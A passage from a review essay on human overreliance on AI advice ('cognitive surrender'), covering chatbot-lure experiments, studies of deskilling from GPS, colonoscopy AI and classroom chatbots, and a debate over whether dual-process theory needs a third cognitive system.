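| Correct when the chatbot gave the lure | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed a right answer after consulting | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode a lure after consulting | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduce surrender without eliminating it. With both, people overrode wrong advice twice as often and followed right advice slightly more, so they weren't simply rejecting all advice. But they were also much better at solving the problems without the chatbot, and people who can solve a problem are more likely to reject a wrong answer to it. Compared with working unaided, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in the unpaid group (from 42.4% to 30.7%) and by 18.7 points in the paid group (from 64.2% to 45.5%). This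 difference could be due to chance, because each person solved only one problem unaided. Still, the results don't show that pay and feedback made wrong advice less harmful, since they may just have made people try harder on every problem, with or without the chatbot.

Participants in this study also reported their confidence after every problem. They were more confident with the chatbot than without it (82.2% versus 77.5%), and about equally confident whether its advice was right or wrong.

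### Who follows wrong advice

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Trust also predicted following the chatbot in Study 2. However, participants answered the trust questionnaire after the problems, so trust and reliance on the chatbot may each have increased the other.

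The findings on need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) are less consistent. In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition used the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong, but once they had consulted it, they followed it about as often as anyone else. People with higher fluid intelligence followed wrong advice less often. In Study 2, neither trait predicted who followed the chatbot.

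When Shaw and Nave combined all three studies, people high in either trait showed a smaller gap between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice. The researchers see this as resistance to surrender. But someone who can solve all seven problems alone doesn't need the chatbot's help, so she would show no gap even if she never examined its reasoning. To separate resistance from ability, researchers would have to compare people who do equally well unaided.

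### What answers reveal about thinking

Shaw and Nave also classified the trials on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted 73.2% as surrender (the person gave the lure), 19.7% as offloading (the right answer) and 7.1% as failed overrides (some other wrong answer). Because this scoring uses only the answers, very different thinking can get the same label, as these four invented cases show:

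| What the participant did | Her answer | How Shaw and Nave would score it | What a record of the process would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought of 10 cents, then asked the chatbot, which agreed | 10 cents | Surrender | The same answer before and after |
| Worked out 5 cents, then dropped it as soon as the chatbot said 10 | 10 cents | Surrender | A changed answer and no checking |
| Checked the chatbot's explanation but missed the error | 10 cents | Surrender | A changed answer after an attempt to check |
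| Asked the chatbot, ignored it and solved the equation | 5 cents | Offloading | Her own working, with nothing from the chatbot |

The second case is the only clear example of someone giving up her own judgment. The time limit in Study 2 makes the scoring even harder to interpret. It reduced the share of offloading to 6.2% and raised the share of failed overrides to 13.8%. But the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so some of the failed overrides may have come from people who were still checking.

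The simplest improvement is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's, much as two-response experiments record an intuition before deliberation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used this method. In its first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to defend and to be as persuasive as possible. After each discussion, the students answered again and learned the correct answer.

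On the fifth question the assistant always disagreed with the student's first answer, so any student who then agreed with it had changed her mind. 95% of students switched to its answer if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 61% did if it had been wrong on all four. The researchers had picked a question that each student was unsure about, and they estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. On average, the students' confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

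These results show influence much more directly than a follow rate does, but they do not necessarily show surrender. The assistant argued for its answer, and a student who changed her mind after weighing a bad argument had thought about the question. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition resisted best. This supports Shaw and Nave's finding on that trait. It is also harder to attribute to people never needing the AI, because the assistant had challenged an answer they had already given.

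Researchers can also record whether people look at the evidence. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about events such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Everyone could watch short news videos containing the answers, and two of the three groups could also ask an AI that had processed the videos. For one of these two groups, the AI was helpful for two rounds and then gave false answers in the third.

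In that last round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of the answers right. Those who had watched it were 5 to 9 points less accurate than people who watched without an AI. Few people checked the AI's answers. In the logs for short videos, 7.9% of responses in the helpful condition came from people who had asked the AI and then watched the relevant part, compared with 15.7% in the deceiving condition. Confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

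Skipping the video could be reasonable. When the AI was helpful, people who skipped it were only 5 to 8 points less accurate than those who watched, and the AI saved them time. The people it later deceived had just seen it give two rounds of good answers. Møller and colleagues can therefore identify who did not check, but they cannot tell which of those people should have known to check.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used GPT-4 for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers had planted plausible errors in GPT-4's replies. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. Those who let many through often skipped the reading, copied whole sections and kept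 going back to the AI's reply.

One of the patterns does not fit the idea of surrender well. Some people hesitated over a wrong reply and asked follow-up questions, but accepted it in the end. Their final answers alone would not distinguish them from people who had pasted the reply without reading it. Liu and colleagues say that outcome measures in general can't distinguish rational reliance from blind compliance.

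*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of reliance based on how a person might otherwise have done the task. The measure detected that people relied on AI more under time pressure, which counts of AI use and people's own reports did not detect. The steady rate of chatbot use in Shaw and Nave's Study 2 may therefore hide a change in how people used it. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) point out that taking longer does not show that someone is checking, because a person can hesitate for a long time and then accept a wrong answer.

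### Replications and real errors

No other group seems to have published an exact replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments. Their own Study 3 gave results consistent with Study 1. Its unpaid group scored within about 3 points of the Study 1 participants in each of three conditions, which were no chatbot, right advice and wrong advice.

Fabio and colleagues used the same kind of problem but supplied the answers. Their 103 participants judged whether each answer, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a "Computer", was correct. People accepted 54% of the lures labelled "ChatGPT" and 50% of those labelled "Computer", not a significant difference. They accepted right answers to such problems about as often (51% and 47%), so they could not tell right answers from lures. This fits the first calculation, since a lure can convince people without the help of ChatGPT's reputation. However, the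 "Computer" label may carry some authority of its own, because in a separate test with no labels, 35 people accepted only 35% to 38% of the lures.

Shaw argues that studies of cognitive surrender need a live AI that people are free to ignore. In an interview for Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), he said that showing people a supposed AI answer is not the same as letting them decide whether and how to consult one. He called his own experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" rather than a full account of everyday use. He and Nave planned field studies in medicine, law and education, he said.

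The largest related set of experiments used errors that a model had made by itself. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up its answers, which were almost always wrong.

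Without pay, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI only 9.2%. People with AI also admitted ignorance less often. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without it. In a later experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the figures were 1% and 35%. Average confidence, in the one experiment that measured it, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

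These questions have no built-in lure, so people had less reason to arrive at the AI's wrong answer on their own. And since people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. This is good evidence that wrong advice can displace right answers even when the advice doesn't match a common intuition. It doesn't show how often this happens in daily life, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often correct when the researchers tried them, though all three missed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

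Current models easily solve problems like the bat and ball, and GPT-4o gave the lures because Shaw and Nave had instructed it to. Models' remaining errors differ from these lures in ways that affect how people respond. They occur in far fewer than half of answers, so access to the AI is more likely to help on average, but people also get less practice at catching mistakes. They often concern facts the user doesn't know, whereas a lure matches the user's intuition.

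Real errors can also be harder to check. A participant who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices in a few seconds, but someone who doubts what the AI tells her about a film can't check it by reasoning alone. She has to remember the scene or find another source. Following a lure therefore suggests that a person didn't use an ability she had, but when she follows an invented fact, the problem seems to be that she didn't recognize the limits of what she knew. The remedy in that case is to look the fact up or say "I don't know".

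### Getting people to check

Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together in their third study, so its results can't separate the effects of the two. The film experiments tested pay alone. In one, people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with AI consulted it slightly less, on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. This was still about half the accuracy of paid participants without AI (33%). Pay hardly changed how often they declined to answer, although it had a small effect in a later experiment with a reminder of the stakes before every question.

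Jones and colleagues tested whether feedback changes which AI assistants persuade people. When participants learned the correct answers, assistants that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable advantage for the assistants that had been right. Pay can give people a reason to be careful, but they can't learn from it which AI to be careful with. They can learn that from feedback, though outside experiments it often comes late or not at all. For example, someone who takes an AI's career advice may never find out whether it was good.

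In his interview with Dolan, Shaw recommended that people form their own answer before using AI to challenge or refine it. This would at least let them notice when the AI disagrees with them. But the students who argued with GPT-4.5 had all answered first, and most still gave way on the final question, so answering first is not enough when people are unsure of their answer.

General warnings seem to have little effect on how people use AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on the subject, cites a study in which the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how people took its advice on diagnoses. The review finds more promise in features that make checking easier, such as links to sources. An explanation may only make an answer feel complete, without helping people check it.

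Asking people to stop and think has worked better. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports an experiment in which some students used ChatGPT freely and others used it with a reflection step. Students who used it freely accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, while those with the reflection step accepted 39.7%. Both groups usually accepted its correct recommendations, so reflection made students more selective about which recommendations they accepted.

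What people reflect on also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan of its steps and a draft. Before they could review the draft, participants in three of the four groups had to answer short questions about the plan:

- **Assumptions:** what the plan takes for granted. For example, a plan to rank complaints by how often they occur assumes that the most common complaint is the most important.
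- **What if:** how the result would change if the AI did one step differently, such as ranking the complaints by how much harm they describe.
- **Both:** the questions about assumptions, followed by the "what if" questions.

The fourth group had no questions. All participants then judged whether the AI's work was ready to use and gave it further instructions.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Adding the "what if" questions did not help further and may have made things worse. This may be because looking for assumptions makes people compare the plan with what the task requires, while imagining a different step can distract them from problems in the plan they have.

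Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although the questions about assumptions worked better. A company that chose between these kinds of question by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

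## Effects of external aids on later unaided thinking

People can make a mistake by accepting a wrong answer from an AI. Working with an AI or another aid for months might also change how well they think without it, for better or worse. Researchers have looked for four such effects, and testing each one requires a different comparison.

| Effect | Example | Comparison that would show it |
|---|---|---|
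| A skill declines | A doctor who used to find small growths by herself now misses more of them | The same people unaided before and after a period with the aid, alongside similar people who never had it |
| A skill never develops | A student whose AI solved all her practice problems can't solve them in an exam | Learners randomly assigned to practise with or without the aid, all tested without it |
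| A bias carries over | Someone keeps making an AI's typical mistake after she stops using it | Unaided judgments by people who worked with a biased aid and by people who did not |
| Effort becomes free for other work | Someone who saves one document remembers the next one better | Performance on the other work, with and without the aid |

When people perform worse after losing an aid, this usually shows only that the aid was helping, though it is often taken as a sign that their skill has declined. For example, a translator might catch 70% of the errors in a draft by herself and 90% with a checking tool. If she loses the tool and goes back to 70%, her performance has dropped by 20 percentage points, but she is as skilled as she was before she used it.

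If she catches only 60% by herself after a year with the tool, she has got worse, though not necessarily because of the tool. Perhaps translators who never used it also fell, from 70% to 65%, because the texts became harder. The effect of the tool would then be:

(60 − 70) − (65 − 70) = −5 percentage points

Even those 5 points might reflect a lost habit of looking carefully rather than a lost skill, and the habit could return within days. Testing her again after some practice would help distinguish the two.

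Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues do not make these distinctions when they list "deficits on removal" among the signs that an aid has become part of the mind. They cite research on GPS as evidence that such an aid also "atrophies the capacities it substitutes for". In that research, no one lost access to GPS, and the evidence of decline comes from very few people.

### GPS and spatial memory

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use.

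In one test, participants learned their way around a virtual maze with 12 paths leading out from its centre, surrounded by landmarks such as pyramids and mountains. They saw the paths in pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to an object. They could either remember where the object was relative to the landmarks or learn a rule such as "go left when I see the pyramids". The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs. Participants who had learned the object's location could still find it, but those who followed the rule now chose the wrong path.

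People with more GPS experience did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In a second maze they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). These relationships are weak. GPS experience accounts for only about 5% of the variation in map drawing (−0.22 squared is about 0.05). Of the 55 correlations the researchers report between GPS habits and navigation, 16 were statistically significant, all in the expected direction. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make an expected effect easier to detect.

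About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more at drawing the map (−0.52) and on the second trial with the new pairs (−0.68), but not on the first trial (0.05). These figures are very imprecise because so few people came back. The plausible range for the −0.68 is −0.91 to −0.10.

People with a poor sense of direction may simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot consider this unlikely because participants' ratings of their own sense of direction were unrelated to their hours of GPS use. But the ratings were a poor guide to ability. They did not predict performance in the second maze, and people who rated themselves highly did worse with the new pairs in the first maze. Drivers who navigate badly without realizing it could still come to rely on GPS, for example because they keep arriving late. Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS probably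 caused the decline, but they caution against strong conclusions.

According to *How is GPS used?*, people who depend more on GPS tend to be worse at learning the layout of new places and more anxious about finding their way. This may be because they don't practice navigating on their own, but anxiety could also lead them to use GPS.

There is better evidence that people learn less about a route when GPS guides them along it. Dahmani and Bohbot describe an experiment by Ishikawa and others in which people walked six routes. Those who used GPS were worse at drawing the routes and pointing back to the start than those who had first walked each route with a guide. The GPS users had learned those routes less well, but they hadn't lost any ability to navigate.

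### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Colonoscopy is a good test of whether skills decline, because hospitals already record how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas found. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

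Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI was then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

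Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind of most concern, found per procedure did not change.

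This design is stronger than a comparison between heavy and light users, because the same doctors worked unaided in both periods. But it has no group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also took more patients from their waiting lists in the second period, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The total number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

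The results from the days with AI also raise doubts. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on the days without AI but less than the 28.4% they had found unaided a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But if detection had fallen only because doctors left the searching to the AI, one would expect the AI to make up most of the loss. A change in patients or workload would lower detection on both kinds of day. The data can't settle which explanation is right, because the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment.

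Another reading is that the doctors redirected their effort. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or on judging which growths matter. They write that the Polish study shows this "is already happening", but the Polish researchers did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In a reply to the letter, they described their work as hypothesis-generating.

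In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors across 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
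|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced group. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain after its removal almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure. Some of these doctors performed very few procedures in that last period, one of them only 14.

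For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a small improvement and a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. They are evidence against a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but not against a smaller one. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret, because those doctors should improve with practice. There was no comparison group that trained without AI, so researchers can't tell whether the AI slowed their learning.

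Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who alternates between working with and without AI may search less actively on the days without it, then recover once she no longer expects its help. In that case, the Polish result would reflect a temporary change in attention rather than a loss of skill. A trial could test this by measuring detection on the first day without AI and again several weeks later.

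*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, discusses a Japanese study by Okumura and others that covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years. Detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, while the others stayed about the same. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial contrasts these results with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", although every doctor in the Polish study was experienced.

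*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In medicine, the evidence for lasting decline so far depends on that one uncontrolled comparison, and the later Norwegian study did not find the same effect.

### Skills that never develop

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign them to practise with or without AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with a version of GPT-4 that answered whatever they asked. These students did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on an exam that everyone took unaided.

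Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints prepared by teachers without revealing the answer. These students did 127% better during practice than students who never had AI, but about the same on the exam. The harm therefore depended on what the AI did for students, and the hint group's higher practice scores were a misleading sign of what they had learned.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) examined what students remember of their own work. Computer science students had 30 minutes to complete three short programs. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others Google with AI features turned off. Everyone then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code, and answered them again 48 hours later. The analysis included 55 students.

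| | ChatGPT | Google without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Right after the session, 48% of the students with ChatGPT could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of those without it. This gap hardly changed over two days, so the students with ChatGPT had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

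The students with ChatGPT also spent about a third less time on the tasks, which might explain the whole difference. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust for time, because saving time is part of what the tool does. Their results therefore show the overall effect of having ChatGPT, but not whether students would learn less with it in the same amount of time. The students also did not write a new program unaided at the end. Some of the questions were about details of the submitted code, which a programmer can forget without being any worse at programming. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python in which AI improved performance without a significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

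Of the 29 students who had ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar do not report recall separately for these two groups. Even if they had, a difference in recall could reflect prior skill, because students chose how to use ChatGPT and those who wrote their own code may already have been better programmers. A follow-up could assign students to one method or the other.

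To find out whether learning has changed outside experiments, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. The researchers compared word problems, which students can easily copy into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and adjust a graph on the screen. Since ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems has fallen by about 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. Over 11 quarters this adds up to:

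1 − 0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.27

Students' time on word problems fell by about 27%. It fell by 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, but did not change among fifth-graders. In college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when nobody was supervising them. This is good evidence that many students use AI for these problems.

To see whether students were learning less, the researchers looked at 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests. The odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% over the same 11 quarters, again relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have solved 60% of the word problems, a 25% fall in odds (from 1.5 to 1.125) means they would now solve about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true fall in odds could be anywhere between 2% and 44%.

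In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%. The researchers argue that only AI can readily explain why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. AI is the obvious explanation for the rise, since unsupervised students can ask a chatbot during the test. But the fall could have a separate cause. For example, if students had become weaker readers, they would do worse on supervised word problems but could still get the answers from AI when unsupervised.

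The researchers did not observe AI use directly, and they measured study time in a different group of students from the one that took the placement tests. They describe the pattern as cognitive surrender across a population, but they measured how quickly students answered, not whether students scrutinized an AI's reasoning. Bastani's experiment makes it more plausible that AI caused at least part of the fall, because practising with unrestricted AI made students in that experiment do worse.

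### The essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the study that attracted the most public attention, but its evidence about later thinking is weaker. The researchers assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, in three sessions over several months. They used EEG, which records electrical activity on the scalp, to measure how strongly signals from different parts of the brain were connected.

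The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Bergh and Vassar found something similar with code. Someone who has less to do may show less activity of this kind, so weaker connections while using ChatGPT are not evidence of decline.

The evidence about later unaided writing comes from a fourth session with only 18 participants. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, while the other nine, who had written without tools, now used it. Those who stopped using ChatGPT had weaker connections between brain regions than the group without tools had by its third session. Kosmyna and colleagues saw this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a lasting harm from relying on AI.

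The education researchers Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone offered a simpler explanation. The group without tools had practised writing unaided three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time in the study. A fair comparison would have given them three unaided sessions too. In a later comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticized the preprint's small sample, EEG methods, inconsistent reporting of results, and lack of information needed to reproduce the analysis. The recall result does not depend on the EEG, but it measures what people remembered of one essay, not whether they had become worse writers.

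### Biases that outlast the aid

People can also learn an aid's mistakes and repeat them without it. In 2023 the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested this in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of tissue samples and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. Some received recommendations from an AI that consistently misclassified one type of sample. They misclassified that type more often than people without the AI, and continued to do so when they later classified samples by themselves.

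While the AI is giving advice, a person may follow it without believing it. If she keeps making the same error in the unaided phase, that suggests she has learned something wrong. The comparison with people who never had the AI also shows that the difficulty of the samples alone does not explain the error. But the participants were not doctors, and they did the unaided phase soon after the aided one, so the results don't show whether an experienced doctor would develop such a bias or how long it would last.

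Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2025) studied how a bias can grow as it passes between people and AI, in experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In one experiment, people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, slightly too often. An AI trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time.

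A new group of people then did the task with this AI. They judged each set before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The share of sets they initially called sad rose from about 50% to about 56%. Since they had not yet seen the AI's answer for that set, its earlier answers must have influenced them. When people saw answers from other people instead, the bias did not grow in this way, partly because people's answers were less biased than the AI's.

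A shift of 6 percentage points is modest, and it occurred within one session while the AI was still taking part, so it does not show that people remain biased for weeks. The shift still suggests that asking people to answer first, as Shaw recommends, gives only partial protection, because the AI's previous answers may already have affected their judgment.

People can learn good habits in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged the direction of moving dots, and those who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate themselves. Lasting influence alone therefore does not establish cognitive colonization, because what a person learns from an AI, whether right or wrong, may not serve anyone else's aims.

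### When aids help people learn

The clearest evidence that an aid can free effort for other work comes from a 2015 study by the psychologists Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone. People studied one list of words on a computer and then a second list. They remembered the second list better if they had saved the first one before moving on.

Saving did not help when people had reason to think the computer might lose the file, or when the first list was so short that remembering it took little effort. Saving also improved memory only for the second list, so a test of the saved list alone would show only worse memory (the Google effect).

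People also have to put the effort an aid saves to good use. In the programming experiment, students with ChatGPT finished almost eight minutes sooner on average, but Bergh and Vassar did not give them anything else to learn. The students could have used that time for a fourth program or a break. To find out whether AI improves learning overall, researchers would have to give both groups the same total time and test everything they had studied.

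AI can also help people learn the material it is helping them with. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active classroom teaching for 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic with the tutor and another in class. The tutor took them through problems one step at a time, and its instructions included correct solutions so that it would not have to work them out. Tests showed that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, usually in less time. The tests came soon after the lessons, so they do not show how much students retained.

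Doctors may benefit from similar help during their training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who had trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in their ability or teachers could easily explain the result.

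Asking an ordinary chatbot to act as a tutor doesn't guarantee the same result. One student in the programming experiment told ChatGPT to reply with questions and hints instead of solutions. The conversation went in circles, and ChatGPT contradicted itself. The student ran out of time on the second program and never started the third.

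## Whether external aids justify adding a system

A student who learns from a textbook full of errors may repeat them long after she has sold the book, but nobody would call the book a system of thought. Lasting effects on thinking therefore do not settle whether dual-process theory needs a System 0 or a System 3. The case for adding one has four premises, which are clearest in Shaw and Nave's version:

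1. Dual-process theories confine thinking to the brain.
2. AI now makes inferences, whereas older aids mostly stored information.
3. People use AI in ways that Systems 1 and 2 do not explain.
4. Older concepts, such as cognitive offloading and automation bias, do not explain them either.
5. So a theory of how people think needs another system.

The argument also assumes that a gap in the theory calls for a new system. A new concept might fill it just as well.

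### Reasoning outside the brain

Most dual-process theorists describe only what happens in one person's head, but the theory doesn't require this. On Frankish's "virtual" view of System 2, people deliberate by manipulating symbols, which they can write down or imagine.

Shaw and Nave could reply that a person who divides 952 by 7 on paper still does every step herself, whereas someone who asks a chatbot gets 136 without doing any of them. The virtual view therefore allows for external symbols but not for external reasoning. That is true, but it isn't obviously a fault, because a theory of how the brain reasons doesn't have to cover reasoning done elsewhere. Shaw and Nave want to explain how people reach decisions by any means available, and a theory of the brain is too narrow for that. Including chatbots in that explanation doesn't by itself make them a third system of the same kind as Systems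 1 and 2.

AI clearly makes inferences, as the second premise states, but so did much older methods. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a 1954 review of 20 studies in which statistical formulas outperformed human judges at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. Unlike those formulas, a single AI model can answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. This distinguishes AI from Otto's notebook, but not from a knowledgeable friend, who also makes inferences and can discuss many subjects.

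### Accepting an answer as an act of trust

The third premise is harder to defend. A person who accepts an AI's answer has to judge, however briefly, that it is worth accepting. This judgment can be Type 1, as when a confident tone makes the answer feel right, or Type 2, as when she recalls how often the AI has been right about similar questions and considers the consequences of a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that reflective people are more willing to ask AI for advice. *Who resists algorithmic advice?* reports four studies with 2,450 people, in which those with higher CRT scores were more likely to seek advice from AI rather than from a person, partly because they expected the AI to be more accurate. A high score shows that someone tends to reflect, but she may not have reflected before asking. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people turn to AI only to avoid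 thinking. The result is also compatible with Shaw and Nave's finding that people with higher fluid intelligence followed wrong advice less often, if people who value good advice are also better at recognizing bad advice.

Shaw and Nave's best reply is that trust explains why a person accepts an answer but not what the answer is. Two equally trusting people will reach opposite conclusions if one's chatbot is right and the other's is wrong, so predicting their decisions requires knowing about the chatbots. But the same is true of two patients with different doctors. Predicting what people conclude without knowing what information they received has never been a goal of dual-process theory.

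The theory does lack an account of how people choose between thinking harder and asking for help. Gilbert's model of reminders suggests how to supply one without a third system. Suppose that a person who deliberates has a 70% chance of solving a problem but would pay 30 cents to avoid the effort. If she asks an AI, her chance is 60% and the effort is worth only 5 cents. These numbers are invented. If a right answer earns her V dollars, the two options are equally good when:

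0.7V − 0.30 = 0.6V − 0.05

V = 2.50

She should ask the AI when the answer is worth less than $2.50 and work it out when it is worth more. She could follow this rule intuitively or deliberately. The rule implies that higher pay makes people consult a less reliable AI less often. In the film experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paid participants did consult the AI slightly less. A model of this kind treats the AI as one of the person's options and leaves the choice to Systems 1 and 2, though it would need testing against how people actually choose.

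### Surrender and epistemic deference

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues dispute the fourth premise. They argue that cognitive surrender is just epistemic deference, which philosophers have long studied, and that a patient who trusts her doctor or a busy manager who trusts a confident colleague does the same thing. AI may be faster and more available than the doctor or the colleague, but in their view this difference in degree doesn't justify adding a new cognitive system.

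They cite the philosopher Benjamin Lange for the idea of deference. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Lange asks when people ought to defer and compares two policies towards an AI that is more reliable than its user. Under preemption, the AI's verdict replaces the user's own reasons. Under the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, the user adds the verdict to her own reasons and gives it substantial weight.

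An invented example shows what is at stake. A doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 scans show a tumour:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 75 | 5 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 |

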